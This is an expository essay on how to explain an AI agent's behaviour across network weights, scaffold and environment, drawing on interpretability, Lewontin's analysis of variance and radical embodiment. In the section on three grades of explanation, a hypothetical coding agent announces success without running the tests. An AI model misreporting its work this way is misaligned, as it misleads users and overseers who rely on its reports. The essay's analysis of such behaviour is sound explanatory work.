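# Explaining an AI agent's behaviour: network weights, tools and environment

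## What an AI agent consists of and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained neural network works in a loop with other software. The network, usually a large language model, receives text and produces text. Some of the text it produces is a request to act, for example to run a command or change a file. The other software carries out the request and returns the result to the network, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Examples include coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

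Someone who wants to know why an agent did what it did can look inside the network, or at the things the network is connected to. The field of mechanistic interpretability has developed methods for looking inside. Radical embodiment, a tradition in the philosophy and science of mind, holds that an account of an animal's cognition is incomplete if it covers only the brain. AI agents raise the similar question of whether an account of the network alone is enough, because so much of what they do passes through software, files and people outside it.

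### One request through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the example of a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Codex puts other text before this request: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, rules about which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The network's context is all the text it receives at one step. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) states that "the model acts only on what is in its limited input window".

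The network computes an output from this context using its weights, which are numbers that training fixed and that stay the same whatever the task. The values it computes while processing each input are called activations, and they differ from context to context. In Bolin's example, the output is a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.

The network cannot run the command itself. The scaffold does this. It is the software that builds the context, runs tool calls, stores notes and determines when to stop. Many engineers call it the harness, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. Codex runs the command and appends the file's text to the context. The command shell is a tool, an operation that the scaffold makes available to the network. The file and the user belong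 to the environment, which is everything outside the network and scaffold that responds to the agent's actions.

The second pass uses the same weights, but the context now includes the README. The activations therefore differ, and the next output can depend on what the file contains. That output might be a command that writes a diagram into the file. Codex runs the command, appends the result and queries the network again. The loop ends when the network produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin calls everything from the request to that message one "turn", so a turn can contain hundreds of passes. In the example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the context grows again.

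Codex resends the conversation history with every query. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. From then on, the information available to the network depends on how well that list preserves the important parts of the history.

Some notation helps to keep the parts separate. Let W stand for the weights, cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the output and oₜ for the result that comes back. In the simplest case:

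- the network supplies a probability for each possible output, P(aₜ | cₜ; W);
- the tools and environment, in state eₜ, return a result and change state, (oₜ, eₜ₊₁) = h(eₜ, aₜ);
- the scaffold builds the next context, cₜ₊₁ = g(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

A trajectory is the sequence of contexts, actions and results in one run. An agent succeeds or fails over a trajectory, and *From Features to Actions* (2026) contrasts this with the older setting for explainable AI, where a system computes y = f(x) and the explanation concerns a single prediction.

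### Control outside the network

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how much of an agent's control lies in the scaffold. The title alludes to Descartes' division of mind from body, but the paper uses the term for a software design and disclaims any thesis about minds. The cut separates a learned network, which emits text, from the scaffold, the engineered software that determines what the text brings about. The scaffold commonly handles memory (what to store and how to present it later), permissions, retries after a failed action, and stopping. The network can take account of these arrangements only when the scaffold writes them into the context.

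Stopping rules show how much the designs vary. Among the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Pi runs until the network makes no more tool calls, with no limit on the number of turns. Google's Gemini CLI has a default limit of 100 turns. Hermes, from Nous Research, allows 90 passes by default and rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without new evidence that the change works. OpenCode prompts the user after three identical tool calls in a row. A closing message that ends a run in Pi could therefore be rejected in Hermes, prolonging the run, even if the same network wrote it.

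It is harder to say how much of the behaviour comes from the scaffold. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis which found that only about 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic, while the rest covers functions such as safety controls and tool handling. But the codebase doesn't include the network's weights, so this figure measures little besides engineering effort. *The Cartesian Cut* describes "wrapper sensitivity", in which small changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions or stored memory alter what an agent does on the same task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 passed between 34 and 37 of 45 tasks in every version of Claude Code tried, including one without file-editing tools and one a year old. However, similar pass counts don't show whether the agent reached its results in the same way.

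The division between scaffold and weights can also change. When developers train a network on whole tool-using runs and reward good outcomes, control over matters such as when to stop or how to recover from an error can move from the scaffold into the weights. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this will happen more. Two agents might then stop at the same point, one because of a line of code and the other because of its training.

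### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's outputs by finding the internal parts and steps that cause them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects it with the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. An investigator who knows the mechanism should be able to tell what to change to get a different result. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) observes that the use of "mechanistic" has broadened from causal analysis towards almost any work with a model's internals.

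A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher averages the activations over many contexts about cats, gets something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], and treats the line from zero to that point as the "cat" direction. The researcher can then compare new activations with that direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly warns that methods that study activations in isolation and break them into components may describe patterns that play no part in the model's own computations.

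Interventions give better evidence of cause. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run and checks whether the output changes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differ in a controlled way. If inserting a layer's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the clean output, that layer has a causal effect on the output. For a coding agent, the two inputs might be the same test log with the word "passed" in one and "failed" in the other. Steering adds a vector to the activations to shift behaviour, and researchers often build the vector from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering is among the most direct tests of whether a feature influences the output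 or merely accompanies it.

### Embodied views of cognition

The case for looking beyond the network comes from the study of animals and people, and its supporters disagree among themselves. Embodied views hold that the body shapes cognition, although a weak version attributes this influence to the brain's representations of the body. Embedded views add that surroundings influence thinking and make it easier. When someone does a sum on paper, for example, the paper helps a process that takes place in the head. Extended views hold that the paper can sometimes be part of the process. This is a claim about constitution (being part of something) rather than causation or influence. Radical embodiment, which philosophers such as Anthony Chemero defend, holds that cognition consists in the dynamics of brain, body and environment together and is not fundamentally the processing of internal representations.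 Embedded and extended views can keep such representations. The radical view emphasises coupling, in which two systems continually affect how each other changes.

An AI agent's weights do not change during an ordinary run, so only the running network, with its changing contexts and activations, can be coupled to anything. The connection is also narrow, because the network and its scaffold communicate through text, which *The Cartesian Cut* contrasts with the dense, continuous signalling between parts of a brain. This makes it easier to draw a boundary around the network in an agent than around the brain in an animal, which is one reason to study the network by itself.

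### The two poles

The case for explaining an agent by looking inside its network rests on a comparison with software. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, writes that "neural network parameters are in some sense a binary computer program", which researchers can try to reverse engineer. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes the work as going "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states a larger aim, to "completely specify a neural network's computation". The notation above partly supports this approach, because once the context cₜ is given, the scaffold and environment have no further effect on the probabilities of the next output.

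The same notation also shows that the weights do not determine which contexts will arise. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) take the opposing position in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They argue that traditional interpretability fails with agents because its methods are "local and model-centric", whereas an agent's reasoning is spread over the whole system and develops during the run. They describe a perception error that does no visible harm at first, constrains the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and ends in failure at the seventh step. An explanation of any single choice would miss how the error led to the failure. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) model this wider system mathematically, with memory, tool outputs and physical states evolving together "as a coupled dynamical system". *Questionnaire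 Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor basis for predicting how an agent will behave, because the inputs, outputs and interactions are all different inside a scaffold.

Both sides are more moderate than their slogans suggest. Zhu and colleagues base their argument on a scenario, not an experiment, and they accept that existing methods work for individual components. None of these AI researchers' arguments depends on the radical embodied claim that internal representations are unnecessary. On the other side, nobody seems to claim that weights alone fully explain what an agent does. Even Olah's comparison counts against that claim, since what a program does depends on its input. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the standard methods need activations from a run of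 the network, access to its internal states, or both.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) comes closest to the literal position. It trains a language model to answer questions about another network from that network's raw weights, without running it. The target networks had about 2,000 weights each, and the paper presents the method as a complement to studying activations and behaviour. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) likewise uses no dataset in analysing CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and neither paper makes a claim about agents.

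One reader's comment under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* explains why more progress of this kind might still fall short. However well an investigator understands the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, they cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. Other commenters still hold that understanding the weights is the ultimate goal. The two opinions are compatible if understanding a network and judging its use are different tasks.

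### Three grades of explanation

Explanations of an agent fall into three grades, according to what they draw on.

- A **weights-only explanation** draws on the weights without running the network on any input.
- An **internal explanation** draws on the weights together with activations on chosen inputs.
- A **coupled explanation** also cites the scaffold, tools or environment.

Whether an explanation is weights-only or internal depends on its evidence as well as its subject. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation for each individual weight but tests it on data, so the explanation counts as internal. Running the network can also reveal things that the weights do not show directly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compared reading the weights with running the network on the prompt "The team completed all". A strong connection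 visible in the weights also appeared in the run, along with others that depended on the earlier words.

Suppose a coding agent edits a program and then announces success without running the tests. A weights-only explanation might identify a structure in the weights that favours closing messages after edits. An internal explanation might show through patching that the activations produced by the edit's result, "file saved", made the closing message likely at that step. A coupled explanation might add that the scaffold accepted the message, whereas a guard like the one in Hermes would have sent the agent back to check its work. The missing guard explains why the run ended there, but not why the network produced the message.

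## Stating which behaviour is to be explained

A question about an agent's behaviour can concern a single output, a disposition, a whole trajectory or an outcome in the world. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent's first edit doesn't work, its second does, and the user installs the repaired program. Someone could ask why the network wrote that second edit, given the context it had received. They could also ask why this agent usually edits the program and rarely deletes the failing test, why the run went through one failure before it succeeded, or why the program works now.

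In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) similarly distinguish between the text a model produces, the action an agent takes and the consequence for the organisation that uses the agent. In their example, a customer-support agent may respond to the same message by asking a clarifying question in one run, checking the account in another and recommending that the case be passed to a human in a third. Two of these runs could still end in the same refund, leaving a difference in action to explain but no difference in outcome.

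A disposition is a tendency over a range of contexts, so evidence for one supports a claim only about the contexts that were tested. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, report that agents working on scientific problems gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs they analysed. They attribute this to the model and not to the scaffold, and they found little difference in performance between the two scaffolds they tested. But the 68% comes only from runs in ReAct, a scaffold in which the network writes out its reasoning between tool calls, so it can't show by itself that the same network would ignore evidence as often in another scaffold.

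### The loop as a probability

A slightly fuller version of the earlier notation shows how much of each kind of behaviour the weights settle. It differs in three places:

- The policy, π_W(aₜ | cₜ), is a shorter name for the network's output probabilities, P(aₜ | cₜ; W).
- The scaffold function, cₜ = g(Hₜ), now takes in the record Hₜ, which holds the task and every earlier output and result.
- The transition, T(oₜ, eₜ₊₁ | eₜ, aₜ), replaces h and gives a probability for each possible result and next state, instead of a single definite one.

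Because g works on the whole record, it can shorten old material, leave it out or bring it back later. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) writes the scaffold's other jobs as separate procedures. Here, T covers carrying out the action, including the software's parsing of the network's text, and the stopping rule fixes the number of steps, n.

The context may not match the state of the environment. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) models the loop as a partially observable decision process, in which the environment may contain information that the network never receives. If another program changes a file after the agent has read it, eₜ contains the new version while cₜ still contains the old one.

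The probability of a trajectory follows from a general rule: a sequence of events has a probability equal to the product of each event's probability given everything before it. For the first step this gives P(e₁) × π_W(a₁ | c₁) × T(o₁, e₂ | e₁, a₁). The second step multiplies this by π_W(a₂ | c₂) × T(o₂, e₃ | e₂, a₂), where c₂ contains whatever the scaffold kept of a₁ and o₁. The factors are this short because of two assumptions. Earlier events affect the network's output only through its context, and they affect the environment's response only through its current state and the latest action. For n steps:

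P(τ) = P(e₁) × ∏ₜ₌₁ⁿ π_W(aₜ | g(Hₜ)) × T(oₜ, eₜ₊₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

The product includes factors for both the policy and the transition. The scaffold function adds no factor because it returns exactly one context for each record, but a scaffold that used a network to write its summaries would add one. An outcome such as "the tests pass" usually covers many trajectories, and its probability is the sum of P(τ) over all of them.

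OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the standard version of this formula, in which the policy depends directly on the state of the world. The version with g also shows that the same weights and history can produce different outputs if the scaffold presents the history differently.

The weights settle π_W for every possible context, including contexts that never arise. They leave open the starting state, the transition and the scaffold function, and therefore which contexts the network will meet. One can see how these pieces fit together by comparing the probability of the same sequence of actions and results under two arrangements:

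- If only the weights differ, the transition terms cancel and the ratio of the two probabilities depends on the policies alone.
- If only the environment differs, the policy terms cancel.
- If the scaffolds build different contexts, the transition terms cancel but the policy terms remain, because the same network is now responding to different text.

An account of what a scaffold's context-building does to a trajectory therefore needs the network as well.

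Even for a single known context, the policy only gives probabilities for possible outputs. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a step is reproducible only when the weights, the context, the procedure for choosing tokens (the units of text the network produces), the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed. Many developers set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the system pick the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw but not the numerical differences. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or in a batch with others. Computers round each sum, and the order of the additions varies with the batch, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, either may come out highest.

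*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 shifted significantly. These shifts matter little when explaining most dispositions, but they can matter a great deal when explaining why two apparently identical runs diverged. One changed token may lead to a different tool call, after which the contexts differ as well.

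| To be explained | What the weights supply | What else the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | The probabilities of outputs in one context | The context, and how the system picked one output |
| A disposition | The probabilities across a range of contexts | A statement of the range |
| A trajectory | The policy term at each step | The scaffold function, the transitions and the starting state |
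| An outcome | The policy terms in every trajectory that leads to it | The same, plus anything relevant that happens after the run |

### Four meanings of "the weights are enough"

The claim that the weights suffice to explain an agent might mean that they determine what it does. This is true for a disposition over a stated range of contexts, apart from the small numerical effects. For a single output, the context and the method of choosing the output are also needed. For a trajectory or an outcome, the claim is false, as the product above shows.

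A different claim, about discovery, is that an investigator could find the explanation by studying the weights. Something can determine a fact without making that fact easy to find. The published code of a cryptographic hash function, for example, determines its output for every input, yet nobody has a practical way to work back from an output to an unknown input. A network's weights could likewise determine a tendency that researchers notice only when they run the network. The weight-reading method of Kabra and colleagues is some evidence that discovery is possible in very small networks, but very little evidence that it is possible in a large language model.

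The claim could also be about what an explanation has to cite, which depends on the comparison that the question implies. For example, an agent may repair a program when an agent with a different network in the same scaffold fails. An explanation of why only the first succeeded may cite only a difference in weights, because the investigator has held everything else the same. But if the question is why the first agent succeeded today after failing yesterday, the answer can't cite a difference in weights unless its weights have changed.

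The surroundings affect the network's output only through the context, so an explanation of a single output can cite the context without citing the surroundings. An explanation of a trajectory must also account for the contexts themselves, because the second context depends on what the first action brought back. Listing the contexts one by one can also miss a simple pattern. If an agent searches one folder after another and stops when it finds a file, the search may have taken twelve steps because the file was in the twelfth folder, a fact that none of the first eleven contexts contains.

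Finally, someone might mean that nothing outside the network is part of the agent's cognition. This claim is about constitution, and the other three don't settle it. An explanation may have to cite a file because the file caused something, whether or not it was part of any thinking.

### Retries with and without test output

The same weights can lead to very different results, as an invented example shows. A scaffold asks a network to repair a program and runs the tests after each edit. If the tests fail, it asks for another attempt, up to three retries. One version of the scaffold puts the test output into the context, while the other reports only that the tests failed.

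The first edit succeeds with probability 0.3 in both versions. Each retry succeeds with probability 0.5 if the network receives the test output and 0.1 if it doesn't. For simplicity, these chances stay the same however many attempts have failed, though in practice a program that has survived two attempted repairs is probably a hard one. If r is the chance that a retry succeeds, all four attempts fail with probability 0.7 × (1 − r)³, and so:

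P(success) = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − r)³

With test output, this is 1 − 0.7 × 0.125, or 91%. Without it, the figure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.729, or 49%. The probabilities of the individual courses a run can take are:

| Course of the run | Test output returned | Test output withheld |
|---|---|---|
| First edit works | 30% | 30% |
| First retry works | 35% | 7% |
| Second retry works | 17.5% | 6.3% |
| Third retry works | 8.75% | 5.67% |
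| All attempts fail | 8.75% | 51.03% |

How much the test output explains depends on which behaviour is in question. If the first edit worked, the output had no role, because the network never received any. If the run failed once and then succeeded, that sequence was five times as likely with the output as without it. The output raises the overall success rate by 42 percentage points.

The policy is the same in both columns, but its chance of success depends on whether the context includes test output. Someone who understood the network completely could know both chances in advance, which is a good reason to study it. To predict the agent's success, they would also need to know which version of the scaffold it was going to run in.

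Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that its retries succeed with probability 0.2 when it receives the test output. Its overall success rate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.512, or 64%, with the output and 49% without it. Returning the output therefore adds 42 percentage points to the first model's success rate and 15 to the second's. The difference between the models also depends on the scaffold, since it is 27 points when the scaffold returns the output and zero when it doesn't.

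In the example, no single figure describes how much of the agent's success is due to "the environment", in the loose sense of everything outside the network, because the environment contributes a different amount to each model. The average gain of about 29 points matches neither model's gain. The gains would also differ on any other scale that ranks better results above worse ones, such as log odds, because both models start at 49% and finish at different figures.

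For the same reason, it is misleading to assign an ability such as recovering from errors to one component. In the example, recovery depends on both the feedback and what the network does with it. The same scaffold returns the same kind of test output to both models, but one model's retries succeed two and a half times as often. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes error recovery as a property of the scaffold and not of the model, because the model receives only what the scaffold puts into its context. That premise is correct, but models can differ in how well they use what they receive.

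### Why there is no fixed share

Geneticists have had a similar dispute over how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to surroundings. Lewontin (2006) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that the question often has no answer. According to *Diversity and its causes*, Lewontin had already attacked Arthur Jensen's claim that genes explained the difference in average IQ between black and white Americans, and in the 1974 paper he took up the general problem of inferring causes from such statistics.

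Lewontin starts with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would not show who contributed more. When causes interact, Lewontin writes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of an individual event. In the retry example, the causes of a successful repair interact whenever the network has used the test output, so it makes no sense to credit 60% of the repair to the network and 40% to the output.

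Lewontin separates this from telling alternative causes apart, which can be sensible. If a run ended early, an investigator may be able to find out whether the network sent a closing message or the server crashed, either of which could have ended the run on its own.

Researchers often avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences, instead of how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and surroundings happen to be common in the population. The retry example shows the problem. If a researcher runs both models equally often in both versions of the scaffold, an analysis of variance attributes about 69% of the variation in success rates to the scaffold, 15% to the model and 15% to the interaction, meaning the part that depends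 on the particular pairing. If the models and scaffolds stay the same but nine runs in ten use the version that returns test output, the scaffold's share falls to 31%, the model's rises to 62% and the interaction's falls to 7%.

Holding a factor constant also does not necessarily reduce the variation by that factor's share. Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can even increase the total. In this example, success rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points with an equal mix of runs. If the researcher removes all differences between models by using only the first one, the standard deviation rises to 21 points, because that model is more sensitive to test output.

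Even when one factor accounts for most of the variation in a behaviour, changing the other can still make a difference. Lewontin gives the example of inherited disorders of metabolism, where a trait can vary entirely with genes in the present population and a simple change in the surroundings can still transform it. If every scaffold returned test output, all the variation in success would be between models, but withholding the output would still cut the first model's success from 91% to 49%.

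Lewontin recommends studying the "norm of reaction" instead of shares. This is a table of the result for each combination of genes and surroundings. For agents, the table would give the result for each network in each scaffold and environment. The four success rates in the retry example form a very small table of this kind. They support definite causal statements limited to one comparison and one model, such as "for this model, on these tasks, returning the test output raises success by 42 points".

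Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects simply add, so that a change in surroundings has the same effect on every genotype. The mix of the population then no longer affects the estimates. The evidence on whether agents come close to this is mixed. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using a scale based on the odds of success. A statistical test rejected strict addition, but the pairing of model and scaffold accounted for only 5% to 9% of the variation in ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a scaffold's effect on safety scores depended heavily on the benchmark. This interaction was about three times as large as the scaffold's average effect, though both were small. Lewontin warns against relying on a finding that the interaction is small, since a study that covers a narrow range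 of conditions will usually underestimate it.

The model's share in Bulut's analysis also rose from 53% to 81% when the sample shrank from all 166 runs to the 35 in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. Two other groups compared different things and reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with similar coding scores in scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, and found that the scaffold accounted for far more variation than the model did. Ríos-García and colleagues tested models whose reasoning ability differed widely in some fields, in two scaffolds that differed mainly in how the network expressed its actions, and found that the scaffold hardly mattered. Both results can be correct for the systems tested.

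In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) criticises how Lewontin made the case, objecting that the examples don't separate effects from the measurable factors that produce them and so hide how hard it is to work out the factors from the effects. The retry example avoids this difficulty only because its two scaffolds were designed to differ in one known respect. Two commercial coding agents may differ in their instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, and we couldn't tell from a 42-point gap between them which of these was responsible.

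## The case for radical embodiment, tested on a small simulated agent

In the retry example, the surroundings changed a run only by returning or withholding a block of text. In contrast, every movement an animal makes changes what it senses, and what it senses changes its next movement. Radical embodiment began as an attempt to explain such behaviour without internal representations, which are states inside the animal that stand for things outside it. The psychologist François Tonneau lists it among several movements that have challenged the orthodox view that the mind is a representational system.

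### Van Gelder's steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995), in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, compares two devices for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed when its load and steam pressure vary. One repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to move the throttle valve and moves it. The other is the centrifugal governor associated with James Watt, in which the engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

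With θ for the angle of the arms and ω for the engine's speed, van Gelder describes the arms by the equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps the motion. The engine's speed depends in turn on the valve, which depends on θ, so the speed and θ are coupled.

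Van Gelder argues that the governor has no separate steps of measuring and calculating, and that "representing" is too simple a word for the relation between the arms and the engine. The equation shows part of what this means. At a constant speed, the arms would settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), and one could read the speed from the angle. But while the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the same angle can occur at different speeds. Van Gelder suggests that cognition may work more like a governor than like a digital computer, but doesn't claim that a governor thinks.

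William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. This persuaded at least one former supporter of van Gelder to reconsider part of his argument, in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015). Bechtel seems right about how an engineer would work. To find out why the valve closed too late, an engineer would check how well the arms were following the engine. The governor does show that regulation needs no sequence of calculations, but that is a weaker claim than that it needs no representations.

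### The outfielder

A favourite example among defenders of embodied views is the baseball outfielder who runs to catch a high ball. It is natural to suppose that the fielder estimates the ball's speed and direction, predicts where it will land and runs there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a simpler method. Suppose the ball flies straight towards the fielder with horizontal speed v, stays in the air for a time T, and meets no air resistance. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), and it still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to cover. For a fielder who is already standing at the landing point, the angle β at which the ball appears above the horizon follows from:

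tan β = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/2v

The right-hand side grows at a constant rate. If the fielder stands too close to the batter, tan β grows at an increasing rate and the ball goes overhead. If the fielder stands too far back, the growth of tan β slows and the ball drops in front. The fielder can therefore run backwards when the growth speeds up and forwards when it slows down. Keeping the rate steady brings the fielder to the right place without working out beforehand where it is.

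This removes the need to represent the landing point, but the fielder's nervous system still has to respond to how the angle is changing, and one could call that response a representation too. Supporters of the radical view usually answer by citing the psychologist James J. Gibson, who held that the light reaching a moving observer already contains the information needed to act. *Task Dynamics & the (Ecological) Information They Create* (2015) notes that nonrepresentational theories typically depend on this idea. According to these theories, the fielder has no reason to build an inner model of the ball because the ball is in view the whole time.

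### From examples to a general position

Evan Thompson and Francisco Varela set out the position in *Radical embodiment*, a 2001 paper on the neuroscience of consciousness. They take the label and three claims from the philosopher Andy Clark's work in the late 1990s. The first claim is that understanding how brain, body and world work together requires dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. The second is that traditional notions of representation and computation are inadequate. The third is that dividing a cognitive system into inner modules is misleading, because better divisions may cut across brain, body and world. Thompson and Varela describe cycles that link the brain with the regulation of the body, with the senses and muscles, and with other people. They argue that the processes crucial for consciousness may include these links.

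Anthony Chemero's *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) puts more weight on explanation. Chemero objects that describing part of a system such as the governor as a representation adds nothing once the equations account for what the system does, even though such a description may always be possible. Chemero also argues that when an organism and its environment affect each other nonlinearly, so that their contributions don't simply add up, we separate them only for convenience and should treat them as a single system. The point about contributions not adding up is familiar from Lewontin's bricklayers. The claim that we separate the parts only for convenience goes further, since the contributions in the retry example didn't add up either, and we could still easily tell the network from the scaffold.

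### A network of fourteen neurons

Randall Beer's simulated agent is a good test of these claims because a researcher can inspect every number in its network, body and surroundings. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a round body that slides left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it one at a time. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors point upwards in a fan. Each feeds one sensory neuron, and the input is stronger when the object is closer. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and drive two motor neurons.

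All fourteen neurons follow the same kind of equation (with b for the bias, which Beer writes as θ):

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + bⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The state of neuron i is sᵢ, and τᵢ is its time constant, which is larger for slower neurons. The sum adds the outputs of the other neurons, each multiplied by a connection weight wⱼᵢ. The gain gⱼ and bias bⱼ determine how readily a neuron responds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps its output between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the neuron's sensor input, if it has any. Because states change gradually, a neuron's activity at any moment depends on recent inputs as well as the present one.

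Two further equations complete the model. The object's height y falls at a constant rate, dy/dt = −3. Its horizontal position relative to the agent, x, changes with the difference between the motor outputs:

dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + b₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + b₁₄)]

The sensor inputs depend on x and y, so the neurons move the body, and the body's movement changes what reaches the neurons.

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the network's weights, biases and time constants. It varied them and favoured networks that scored well over 24 drops, with higher scores for ending close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of the algorithm's fourteen runs produced agents that averaged more than 90%. Beer analysed the best, which scored 99.83% on the 24 drops and 97.08% on 10,000 drops from random positions. One of its errors was unavoidable because the network and body are symmetrical. When a diamond falls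 from exactly overhead, nothing pushes the agent to either side, so it catches the diamond.

The agent first moves under the object, whatever its shape, and then sweeps from side to side beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The sensors are so coarse that a single snapshot from early in the fall would barely distinguish the shapes, and Beer thinks the sweeping probably magnifies the small differences.

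Beer then tested shapes that had not occurred during evolution, blending a circle with a diamond in proportions set by a number α, from 0 for a pure circle to 1 for a pure diamond. The agent switched from catching to avoiding at about α = 0.3, although it also caught many shapes near α = 0.85, which were almost diamonds. It responded more differently to two shapes on opposite sides of the 0.3 boundary than to two equally different shapes on the same side. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception, and the standard example is that people hear a continuous range of speech sounds as one consonant or another.

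The agent sorted objects mainly by width. A corner on either side was enough to make it move away, while the corner pointing at it made almost no difference. For many kinds of object, the boundary was a width of about 33 units. The circle was 30 units wide and the diamond 42.4.

### Finding the moment of decision

To find out when the agent commits to a response, Beer replaced a circle with a diamond partway through its fall, or a diamond with a circle, and repeated the test with later and later switches. If the agent still behaved as though the original object were there, it was already committed. As the switch came later, the agent alternated between being committed and uncommitted, rather than becoming committed at a single moment. With a circle, it was uncommitted while it first centred itself and largely committed during the first sweep. During the later sweeps it was uncommitted again,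 except at the points where it reversed direction. The commitment became fairly stable only when the response was nearly complete. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to say the agent decided before it acted.

Another agent with the same task gave a different result. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a class paper at MIT, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents from Beer's published design and ran the same test on one of them. After a clear cut-off, changing the shape made no difference to this agent. Fitzpatrick also gave each interneuron a brief "kick" at different times. Only two of the five were sensitive, and only during a limited period, when a kick could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. The replication wasn't exact, because Fitzpatrick's sensors covered a wider field of view. Still, it suggests that coupling with the environment doesn't inevitably spread a decision over the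 whole encounter, and that this was a feature of Beer's particular network.

### Three levels of analysis

Beer explains the agent's behaviour at three levels, beginning with the network, body and object as one system. Sixteen quantities describe this system: the fourteen neuron states, the object's position relative to the agent (x) and its height (y). Sixteen dimensions can't be drawn, so Beer plotted only y from the environment, x from the body and the output of interneuron 9 from the network.

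In this plot, the drops form two bundles of curves, one for each side from which the object can start. The bundles wind around each other as the agent sweeps. When the object is a circle, they cross three times and then merge at the midline, where the agent catches it. With wider objects, the bundles unwind and separate instead of merging after the third crossing. At around α = 0.85, they merge at the third crossing itself, which explains why the agent caught some near-diamonds. Beer reasoned that still wider objects should make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Tests with oversized diamonds found both extra peaks in catching, one at widths from about 48 to 55 and another starting at about 59.

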